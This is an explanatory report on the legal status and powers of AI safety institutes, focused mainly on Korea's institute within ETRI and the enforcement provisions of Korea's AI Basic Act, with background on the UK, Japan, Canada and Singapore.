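# The legal forms and powers of AI safety institutes in Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore

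## What an AI safety institute is and where a power to compel comes from

An AI safety institute is a body that a government sets up or designates to study the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test AI models, develop better testing methods and advise the government on what they find. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore each had one by the end of 2024, and none of the four governments set up its institute as a regulator. The existence of an institute therefore does not show whether anyone in the country can make an AI developer hand over documents, let inspectors into its offices or withdraw a product.

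### What the institutes do

Most of the technical work centres on evaluation, which means giving a model set tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the questions behind the British institute's early tests. They included whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry or biology, or take long sequences of actions on its own, and whether users could talk it out of its safeguards.

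Thorough tests of this sort need model access, which is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model, often before release and with some safeguards removed. Without it, a tester can examine only what any customer can see.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, gave it the job of basic research on AI safety in addition to evaluation. The institute would also pass information between developers, officials, academics and foreign governments on a voluntary basis. It would not regulate, declare any system safe, or be responsible for a decision to release one.

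### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at the end of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called it the world's first. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

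A second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, made these few similar bodies a recognised type of institution. Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore were among the ten countries that, along with the European Union, signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories commended each other's efforts to create "public and/or government-backed institutions" for safety research, testing or guidance, and declared a shared ambition to build an international network. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover a university centre as well as a ministry office. The Seoul Declaration, to which the statement is an annex, is broader still. In the text that the UK government published, the leaders support safety institutes and other relevant institutions "including supervisory bodies". Neither passage specifies whether governments should give their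 institutes authority over companies.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published before the meeting. Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not members. Since then the members have run joint testing exercises and compared their methods. In San Diego in December 2025 they agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The new name omits the word "safety", as the British body's has since February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute.

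Accounts differ on how much the network now does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that the network held its fifth meeting in India in February 2026 and produced a joint document there on where members agree about evaluation. Both accounts can be true, because agreeing on how to test is much easier than testing jointly. On either account, the network gives its members methods and contacts but no authority over developers.

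### What the first comparisons found

Araujo and colleagues wrote a useful early comparison of AI safety institutes for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found that the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they called the "first wave", were all technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They thought Canada's and Singapore's institutes might be similar but had too little information to judge. Korea's did not yet exist when they wrote.

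Araujo and colleagues also thought the lack of powers had been useful, because a body that cannot fine anyone avoids much of the procedure and politics that surround a regulator. Yet they thought being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused might bring stronger enforcement on itself. They document no case of this. If they are right, the voluntary system relied on a threat of compulsion from the start.

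Some critics thought that AI safety institutes concentrated too much on testing models in isolation and neglected bias, fairness or competitiveness. Others thought that the institutes duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. A third criticism was that institutes that depend on companies for access might lose their impartiality. This bears directly on legal form, because an institute that cannot compel access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

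The finding about powers still holds for the institutes themselves. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, repeated that the British institute is not a regulator and listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* says that such bodies generally have no direct regulatory power, though this varies somewhat between jurisdictions. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues had already set apart because it does regulate.

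The law around the institutes has changed since 2024. Japan's AI Promotion Act, a law on AI research, development and use, came fully into force in September 2025, and Korea's AI Basic Act, a broader framework law, followed in January 2026. "No regulatory powers" is still a fair description of the institutes, but no longer of either country.

### Where a power to compel comes from

A public body can force a company to comply with a request only if it has statutory power, meaning authority given by an act of parliament. Without that power it can only ask, even if it has technical skill, a minister's backing and a place in an international network.

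Voluntary agreements need no such authority, so even an institute with the lightest legal form can make them. Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025. Canada's institute has one with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the responsible minister. Such agreements can give testers a great deal, but only while both sides remain willing.

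An institute that cannot compel access to AI models can lose it, as Britain's did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute had no legal power to insist on access, even though it was by far the largest of its kind, with about 200 staff against about 30 in Japan's, and had three years of successful testing behind it.

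The British government has since moved towards compulsion. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a power to inspect AI companies, make developers test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The power could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. The government, not the institute, would hold these powers.

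The bill was still going through Parliament on 24 November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a wider law that would require independent testing of frontier models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone.

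That objection applies at least as much to smaller markets. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction, and a regulator in Singapore or Ottawa has much the same problem. The evidence that regulation reduces access to models is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the EU's AI legislation could explain at most the gap between the two figures, and other European rules may account for some of that.

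### Three questions that people run together

Descriptions of an institute as "statutory", "independent" or "toothless" tend to mix up three matters that vary separately.

If a law names the institute, a later government may need parliament's approval to abolish it, and officials can cite the law when they ask for funding. Without such a law, the executive can reorganise the institute as it likes. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, started in the science department, and the government's website now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. But an act can say that a minister may run an institute without giving that institute any new power over companies.

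An AI safety institute may have its own legal personality, meaning it can sign contracts, own property, sue and be sued in its own name. Otherwise it relies on that of the agency, ministry or university that hosts it. This affects how the institute hires staff, buys computers and protects developers' secrets, and who can be sued if a secret leaks. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and says its layered governance makes it hard to respond quickly. Whether an institute can compel developers does not depend on its legal personality. A university has legal personality but no right to search a software company, and the EU's AI Office regulates developers as part of the European Commission, without legal personality of its own.

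Coercive powers over AI developers, where they exist, may belong to a ministry, a privacy regulator or a minister acting under a law that never mentions the institute. A country can also pass an AI law without creating such powers. Japan's AI Promotion Act, for example, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. For this reason, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy's legal force separately from its content.

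A statute may also let a ministry entrust a task, such as an inspection, to an outside technical body. Under this arrangement, called entrustment, the body acts with the ministry's authority, within any limits the statute sets. Some British proposals would instead separate the technical role from the legal authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator with power to compel model access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

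### The ladder of powers

Coercive power comes in degrees. If officials suspect that a company's chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison, for example, the action they can take depends on how much coercive power the law gives them.

1. **Request.** An official writes to the company and asks for its safety test results. The company may decline, and nothing follows in law.
2. **Duty to cooperate without penalty.** A statute says that developers must cooperate with the government. A company that ignores the letter now breaches a legal duty, but no one can fine it for doing so.
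3. **Power to require information.** The official serves a formal notice, and the company must produce the test results by a set date.
4. **Power to enter and inspect.** Officials go to the company's premises, examine its records and put questions to its engineers.
5. **Power to order.** The ministry instructs the company to take the chatbot offline until it has fixed the fault.
6. **Penalty.** The company leaves the chatbot running, and the authority fines it.

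Actual statutes leave out some of these powers. A law might allow orders but not entry to premises, or set a fine for one breach but not another. The details of the penalty matter most, because a power to require information with no penalty for refusal works in practice much like a bare duty to cooperate.

Model access does not fit neatly into any one level of power. A power to demand documents about a model may not include the power to have outsiders run it with its safeguards off. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop a deployment as separate gaps, each needing its own remedy.

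### How the four institutes began

None of the four institutes began with an act of parliament. Korea's and Japan's opened before their countries had an AI law. Canada's came from a government announcement, and the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) still listed it as active within the ministry in July 2026. Singapore gave the title to an existing centre, which CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network* dates to June 2022.

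| Institute | Host body | Founding date | Founding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research institute | November 2024 | Government decision |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses the secretariat | February 2024 | Government decision, under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation |
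| Canada's institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | November 2024 | Government announcement |
| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University, home of the Digital Trust Centre | May 2024 | Government designation of the existing centre |

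## Korea's institute inside a state research institute

Korea's institute is a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded non-profit research body in Daejeon. ETRI is not a regulator. It opened in 1976 and became known for its work in telecommunications. In the 1990s it commercialised CDMA, a technique that lets many mobile phones share one radio band. At the end of 2015 it had about 2,000 staff, of whom about 1,800 were researchers.

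### What ETRI is in law

"Government-funded research institute" is a legal category in Korea. A statute gives legal personality to the institutes in the science and technology group, so ETRI is a corporation separate from the ministry that oversees it.

ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute on its organisation chart, alongside laboratories for AI, telecommunications and other fields. The institute therefore relies on ETRI's legal personality, and a developer whose secrets leaked during a test would have to sue ETRI.

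With this form, the government did not have to create a new corporation. The drawback is that the testers share an employer with researchers who build AI, and both answer to a ministry whose job includes promoting the AI industry. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* web page also lists support for Korean AI companies among the institute's main aims, and its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* page says the institute wants to help those companies compete and expand abroad. A damaging finding about a leading Korean model would therefore be awkward for the institute, its host and the ministry, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a test result.

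Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced the plan to put the institute at ETRI in the week of the Seoul summit, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). The institute opened on 27 November 2024. The National Assembly, Korea's parliament, passed the AI Basic Act the following month. The Act became Law No. 20676 on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to an English translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The institute therefore worked for almost fourteen months without any statutory basis in force.

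### Article 12, clause by clause

Article 12 of the Act supplied that basis. It begins by allowing the science minister to set up the institute to carry out specialised work on AI safety. AI safety here means protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and maintaining the basis for trust in an AI society, as worded in *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese government summary from the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal.

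English accounts of the law use different verbs. CSET writes that it "establishes" the institute. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview for the Stimson Center, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) writes that the Act called on the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a group of bodies that includes the institute. This difference matters little because the institute was already open. The word "may" in the Act matters more because it allows the minister to run an institute but doesn't require the minister to keep one.

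Article 12 of the Act permits a safety institute but does not require the minister to keep one running. Article 11 similarly lets the minister designate an AI Policy Center to support policy work and research the social effects of AI, but in July 2026 Lee wrote that the creation of this centre "remains unaddressed". The safety institute exists because the government wanted one before the Act and still does.

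The article then lists the institute's tasks, which the Vietnamese summary gives as six:

1. defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
2. research on AI safety policy;
3. research on standards and methods for assessing AI safety;
4. research on safety technology and standardisation;
5. international exchange and cooperation;
6. support for the safe operation of AI systems.

The institute can carry out all of these tasks alone or with willing partners. The third task covers the standards and methods of assessment but does not give the institute a right to assess a particular company's model. Staff can still test a model if its developer agrees, either as research or as support under the sixth task.

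Korea AISI's *Organization* shows three main sections under the director, besides research support. The first handles policy and international work, including the response to AI risks in national security. The second classifies risks, builds the evaluation framework and runs the evaluations. The third does fundamental research. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* adds assessments of AI's impact and a consulting service. Companies that seek the institute's advice have a reason to disclose their problems, unlike companies under investigation.

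Another clause lets the government pay for the institute's operation and projects. Here too, the law permits funding but sets no minimum, so the institute depends on each year's budget.

Article 12 gives the institute no power to compel anyone, so its staff cannot demand documents, enter offices, give orders or impose fines. They can ask a company for its test results, but the company may ignore them because the article imposes no duty to cooperate. They can also report suspected breaches to the science ministry, which can investigate under Article 40 and impose fines under Article 43.

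The National Assembly amended the Act just before it took effect. Article 12 still covers the AI Safety Institute, according to the contents list for the amended text (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The list also includes two new articles, 22-2 and 22-3, on research institutes for AI and AI technology. These articles are in the chapter on technology and industry, which suggests that they concern other bodies, meant to develop AI. They are easy to confuse with the article on the safety institute, especially as Digital Today reported that the amendment created a basis for "an AI institute".

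### Whether the decree ties the institute to ETRI

Korean acts often leave details to a presidential decree, which the government can change without a vote in the National Assembly. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the draft, mentions rules on the operation of the safety institute but does not name ETRI or any other host.

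The president signed the final version, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, and it took effect the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) summarises the decree's transitional rules for the national AI strategy committee, which do not concern the institute. Neither account makes clear whether the signed text names ETRI.

If the decree names ETRI, the government would have to amend it before moving the institute. Otherwise, a ministerial decision might be enough. Neither route would require the National Assembly's agreement, but the government would need an act to give the institute legal personality or powers of its own.

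### What the institute has tested

In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, Kim Dong-won (2026) interviewed the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, for the news site ZDNet Korea shortly before the institute's second anniversary. The director said the institute had evaluated the safety of models in a government programme to build Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products. It had also taken part in assessments at Kakao, the company behind Korea's main messaging app, and at the National Assembly before they deployed AI. It had worked with a research body in Singapore to study how to test the safety of agents, which are AI systems that run programs and use outside services to complete a task.

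The institute did all this without statutory power over anyone, but in each case someone had a reason to cooperate. A developer in a state programme wants the state's support, and a parliament that plans to use an AI system can require a safety test first. Kim Myung-joo did not say whether the programme or the National Assembly imposed such a condition. Public money and public purchasing could still give the institute some of the leverage that Article 12 does not, though much less over a foreign developer that needs neither.

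The director also gave no test results and no example of a developer changing a model because of a test. The interview is good evidence that the institute has found partners, but it does not show how much difference the tests made.

The institute tests recent foreign models as well as Korean ones, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (Jeong Hyeon-jeong, 2026), a report in the newspaper Electronic Times on a visit to the institute's premises in Seongnam, near Seoul. The testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and national security, and for risky behaviour by agents acting on their own. If a model is already on sale, they can begin this work with only a customer's access.

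Testing by a Korean institute can be useful even when a foreign institute has tested the same model because, as Kim Myung-joo pointed out, a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean. The institute hopes to align its methods with those of other countries so that they will accept its results and companies will not have to repeat similar tests in each country.

The institute is also changing its methods. Fixed questions can show how a chatbot answers but reveal little about what an agent will do. The director wants testers to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes its task. In a cyber test, for instance, the agent would have to find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target. Older tests used separate security puzzles instead. The new runs take longer and testers must repeat them, so this testing requires more computing power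 and money.

### The OpenAI memorandum

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI at ETRI's Seoul office. Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* that this was OpenAI's fourth memorandum with a national AI safety institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. The memorandum followed from an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the science ministry.

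The two sides agreed to share knowledge and good practice on methods and benchmarks for evaluating high-risk uses of AI. They will also exchange technical information to help develop tests that reflect Korean language and society, and will keep working towards evaluations that other countries can use. The terms Park describes are useful to a young institute, but they do not include a right to test OpenAI's models before release. Five months later, the institute's director still called access an unsolved problem.

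Park also hoped the memorandum would help with a practical problem in the Act. Some duties depend on whether a developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of basic calculations, to train a model. Officials cannot easily check that figure without the developer's help, so the institute would have to rely on the developer's goodwill to find out whether those duties applied. Park describes the threshold as a test for transparency duties, whereas the ministry's release on the draft decree ties it to the duty to ensure safety. The ministry's account is more reliable because the ministry wrote the draft.

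### The money for safety

The October 2026 figures on safety spending cover the whole science ministry, and the institute is only one of its concerns. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, obtained the figures from the ministry, and Park Jong-jin (2026) published them in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

| Ministry's budget plan for 2027 | Amount | Share of the ministry's total | Change from 2026 |
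|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance and infrastructure | 6.149 trillion won | 65.2% | up 116% |
| AI safety and trust | 27.4 billion won | 0.3% | up 36% |

The safety budget line, roughly $18 million, must cover evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments, so the institute can expect only part of it. The line did not exist in 2023. In 2024 the ministry budgeted 36 won for performance and infrastructure for every won on safety, and the 2027 plan would raise that to 224 won.

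That ratio makes the neglect look worse than it is. One project to buy servers with graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and nobody would expect safety testing to cost as much. A 36% rise in one year is also substantial. But the models are improving quickly, and the director's account of agent testing implies that each serious evaluation will cost more than the last. A shortage of money would limit the institute even if every developer cooperated with it.

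### What the director asked for

In the interview, Kim Myung-joo said the institute neither licenses AI products nor halts their release. It assesses the risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether a product can be released or a dangerous function needs limits. This matches Article 12. If a developer does not act on a bad result, the institute has to persuade a ministry that the law gives the ministry grounds to step in.

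The director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute still has to solve the problem of model access, because companies do not give it access just because it wants to run a test. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and institutional arrangements while improving the institute's own skills. Diplomacy makes sense for a country whose citizens use American models. Skill also helps, because a developer gains more from a tester who finds real faults, but neither would have much effect on a developer that had decided to refuse access.

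The other request concerned logs, which record the instructions an AI system received and what it then did. If an agent deletes a company's files, for example, investigators can use the log to help determine whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent misjudged a good one. Kim Dong-won reports that the director wants investigators to be able to obtain these records. The proposal also includes a procedure for reporting incidents abroad that harm Korean users and sharing the relevant information. The director spoke of reporting and cooperation, which might mean only a duty with no penalty for ignoring it. If so, companies could withhold embarrassing logs, the ones investigators would most need, without being punished.

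Some of the institute's plans need no new powers. It has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks so that an agent that went wrong during a test could not damage other systems. It hopes to open a portal early in 2027 where the public can report harm from AI and staff can pass cases to the responsible agency. On 12 November 2026, the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned. It can learn from such reports that something went wrong, but the evidence of why will usually be in the company's logs.

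### ITIF's proposal to rewrite Article 12

A year before the interview, the American think tank ITIF had proposed a different change. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) recommends removing the training-computation threshold that Article 32 of the Act uses to decide which models need safety measures, because computation does not reliably predict risk. It also recommends amending Article 12 so that the institute may evaluate AI systems after deployment. The institute would test systems in use in high-impact sectors such as health care, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings.

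ITIF has a good argument for testing models after deployment. A model's behaviour in a hospital depends on the software around it, the staff who use it and the patients, and a test before release can miss all of these. Publishing the findings would also put pressure on careless companies without fines. But testing after deployment comes too late for some dangers. If a model can help someone build a weapon, evaluators need to find out before the public has it, which is when Kim Myung-joo wants access. The two proposals would work better together than either alone, although ITIF offers its own as a replacement for the computation threshold.

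The amendment would also widen the institute's mandate without giving it any power to compel cooperation. ITIF does not propose letting the institute demand a system or its records, and it wants strict limits on the data that the ministry itself can request under Article 40. The institute would have little difficulty testing a public chatbot, since testers can use it like anyone else. A hospital's diagnostic system or an employer's hiring software is not open to the public, so the institute would still need the operator's permission to test it.

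## What Korea's science ministry can demand and order

The Ministry of Science and ICT has the powers that Korea's institute lacks. Under the AI Basic Act, ministry officials can demand data from an AI company, inspect its offices, order it to correct a breach and fine it if it ignores the order. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, and the ministry has said it will not fine anyone before January 2027.

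The Act places duties on companies that develop AI or build products or services with it, but not on people who only use those products. Most companies have few duties, because the main ones cover only generative AI, "high-impact" AI and models that took an exceptional amount of computation to train. These categories can overlap. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and also screens loan applicants. It would have the duties of both a generative AI provider and a high-impact AI provider.

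### Notices and labels

Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. They can do this in the contract, the manual or the terms of service. Companies must also label what generative AI produces. A machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label that users can clearly recognise. *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, written by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum before the enforcement decree existed, notes that artists may display the label in a way that does not spoil their work. Some or all of these duties do not apply if the use of AI is obvious or if a company uses the AI only for its internal business.

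Companies have found these rules harder to apply than they look. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reported in the Electronic Times that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions about the Act by September 2026, and that 212 of them were about Article 31. The ministry had already published detailed guidelines by then.

### The largest models

Article 32 is the part of the Act closest to the work of an AI safety institute. It requires a company to identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout the model's life, and to set up a system for managing those risks and responding to incidents. The company must then submit the results to the science minister.

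The decree limits this duty to models that meet all of these conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total;
- the model applies cutting-edge AI technology;
- the model is likely to affect people's fundamental rights widely and significantly.

Training a model at the first condition's threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. A developer with 100,000 such chips could finish in 29 days, while one with 1,000 would need almost eight years. Nearly every start-up therefore falls below the threshold, but the largest laboratories can easily reach it.

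Shin & Kim do not name any model that meets all three conditions. Computation can be measured, even if only the developer knows the figure, but the other two conditions are open to argument. For example, a developer could admit that its model for writing software meets the computation condition but deny that the model significantly affects anyone's fundamental rights. Digital Today also reports that a model must meet every condition, so a developer needs to win the argument on only one.

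Under this duty, the developer writes a report about its own model. The duty does not require the developer to let the ministry or the institute test the model, or to wait for approval before release. But the developer must also reduce the risks it finds. If a report disclosed a serious danger and no remedy, the ministry could argue that the developer had breached Article 32 even though it had submitted everything on time.

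### High-impact AI

A system that uses an ordinary amount of computation can still fall under the Act if it makes or supports important decisions. CSET's translation lists ten areas of high-impact AI: energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions about the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these areas counts only if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

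Under Article 33, the company must first decide whether its product qualifies, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the product qualifies, Article 34 requires a plan for managing risk, measures to protect users and human supervision. The company must also be able to explain the system's results as far as the technology allows, including the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. It must publish the main points, apart from trade secrets, and keep its records for five years, so investigators should still find some records two years after a harmful decision.

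Article 35 makes it optional to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so a company that wants public contracts has a reason to do the assessment.

Industry complains mainly about the definition of high-impact AI. Six months after the Act took effect, companies still had doubts about the criteria, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Choi Kyoungjin, president of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, and gave this definition as the leading example. The vagueness also hampers the ministry, which must show that a product is high-impact before it can order the company to do anything under Article 34.

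### From suspicion to a fine

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate a company when it suspects a breach of the labelling rules, the safety duties for the largest models or the duties for high-impact AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry can then make the company submit relevant data. It can also send officials to the company's premises to examine business records, operating documents and other important material, under Korea's usual rules for administrative investigations.

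Officials could therefore read the results of a developer's own tests, which might be very informative. But it is doubtful whether they could make the developer give them access to the model to run new tests.

If the investigation confirms a breach, the ministry can issue a corrective order that requires the company to stop the breach and fix it. What the order can require depends on the duty breached. A company that failed to label its videos would have to add labels. If a hospital's diagnostic system had no human supervision, the ministry might order the hospital to stop using it until a doctor could supervise it. The Act does not list forbidden uses, so the ministry must identify a duty that the company breached and cannot order a model off the market simply because it thinks the model is dangerous.

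Article 43 sets the fines. The ministry can impose some of them immediately, but others only after a company fails to comply with its order.

| Breach | Article | Route to a fine of up to 30 million won |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | 31(1) | Direct |
| Failure to label generated content or deepfakes | 31(2) and 31(3) | Only after the company ignores a corrective order |
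| Failure to manage the risks of one of the largest models, or to submit the results | 32 | Only after the company ignores a corrective order |
| Failure to take the required measures for high-impact AI | 34 | Only after the company ignores a corrective order |
| Failure to appoint a domestic representative | 36 | Direct |
| Refusal to cooperate with an investigation | 40 | None |

Oddly, a company can be fined immediately for leaving a sentence out of its terms of service, but if it tells the ministry nothing about the risks of one of the world's most powerful models, it can be fined only if it also defies an order.

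The step in the last row is the weakest. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of grounds for a fine under Article 43 does not include refusing to hand over data or let officials in. Unless another law punishes such a refusal, a company faces no penalty for it. The ministry could still issue an order based on the evidence it had and fine the company for ignoring that order. This would work well enough for a missing label, which anyone can see, but badly where the proof is inside the company.

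### How the investigation power got into the Act

The ministry added Article 40 to the AI bill on 21 November 2024, the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill, which combined 20 separate ones. Members accepted the new article without much discussion, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The five-hour meeting also covered bills on mobile phone sales and digital inclusion, and some members' staff had prepared for it overnight because the committee had spent the previous three days on a hearing for the nominee to lead KBS, the public broadcaster. The full National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026) in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*.

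The ministry told the subcommittee that it needed the power for cases such as deepfake crimes. Such crimes are a good reason to investigate missing labels on deepfakes, but they hardly explain why officials should be able to examine a hospital's risk plan or a developer's training records. Those powers have reasonable arguments behind them too, but the subcommittee had little time to hear them.

The ministry must suspect a breach of particular duties before it can investigate a company. One member's aide, speaking anonymously, therefore overstated its power when complaining that the state could now investigate companies whenever it wanted. But officials can easily suspect a breach when they and companies disagree about what a duty covers.

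Start-ups worried that very little might be enough to trigger an investigation. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* links the concern to investigations that follow a report to the government, for example that a company left out a watermark or did not properly disclose a risk. A rival or an angry customer could send such a report. A large company can leave the matter to its lawyers, but a small one may have to take its founders and engineers off their work for weeks, which could easily cost more than the fine.

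In April 2025 the government promised to ease these worries by writing exceptions into the decree. Industry representatives replied that exceptions would help only if the criteria were clear and specific. Shin & Kim's summary of the final decree describes no exceptions to Article 40, only the temporary grace period.

Civic groups thought the Act was too weak. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a campaign group, objected that the bill imposed no sanctions on AI that harms human dignity, peace or safety. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network made a similar point about the draft decree in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. Korea's Act bans no uses of AI, not even emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which the EU prohibits. A Korean employer could use such a system if it met any duties that applied,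 and an investigator who found no violation would have to let the system keep running.

These complaints are compatible. The ministry has broad powers to look for breaches, but the duties it can enforce are modest and sometimes vague.

### Foreign developers

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may reach further than the EU's AI Act, because an indirect effect might be enough even if the company never put its system on the Korean market. The duties are harder to enforce abroad, since Korean officials cannot inspect offices there on their own authority.

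Article 36 tries to give the ministry someone to deal with. A foreign company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if any of these applies:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, about $690 million;
- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won, about $7 million;
- its AI products or services averaged more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
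- the ministry has already fined it for ignoring a corrective order.

The representative must have a Korean address, and the company must give the ministry the representative's details. The representative's job is to submit the risk results for the largest models, ask the ministry whether a product is high-impact, and support the measures that Article 34 requires. Shin & Kim's list of these duties does not include answering a fact-finding investigation. The ministry would have an address in Korea to write to, but the training records would probably still be abroad.

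Korea's privacy law once allowed foreign companies to appoint unrelated third parties as their representatives, which one lawmaker called merely "formal" compliance. Since April 2025, a foreign company with a business unit in Korea has had to appoint that unit and supervise it properly. The AI Basic Act could have the same problem with companies that have no Korean unit to appoint.

The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has also shown that a Korean authority can put pressure on a foreign developer. In February 2025 it announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app because of possible breaches of privacy law. Losing new Korean users would worry most companies far more than losing 30 million won. But the commission could act only because the case involved personal data, so it would have no grounds to act against a model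 that helped people make weapons but handled their data properly.

### What the grace period suspends

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, when the Act took effect. The grace period covers most of the steps that lead to a fine, including fact-finding investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim, as well as fines themselves, which critics concentrated on. The ministry will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as those that involve deaths or human rights violations and cause serious social problems. Digital Today gives the same account. Corrective orders are based on the findings of investigations, so they should also be rare.

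The duties are in force during the grace period, and a company that ignores them is breaking the law. The grace period is only the ministry's statement of how it will use its powers, so the ministry can presumably extend it or end it after a year without the National Assembly's approval.

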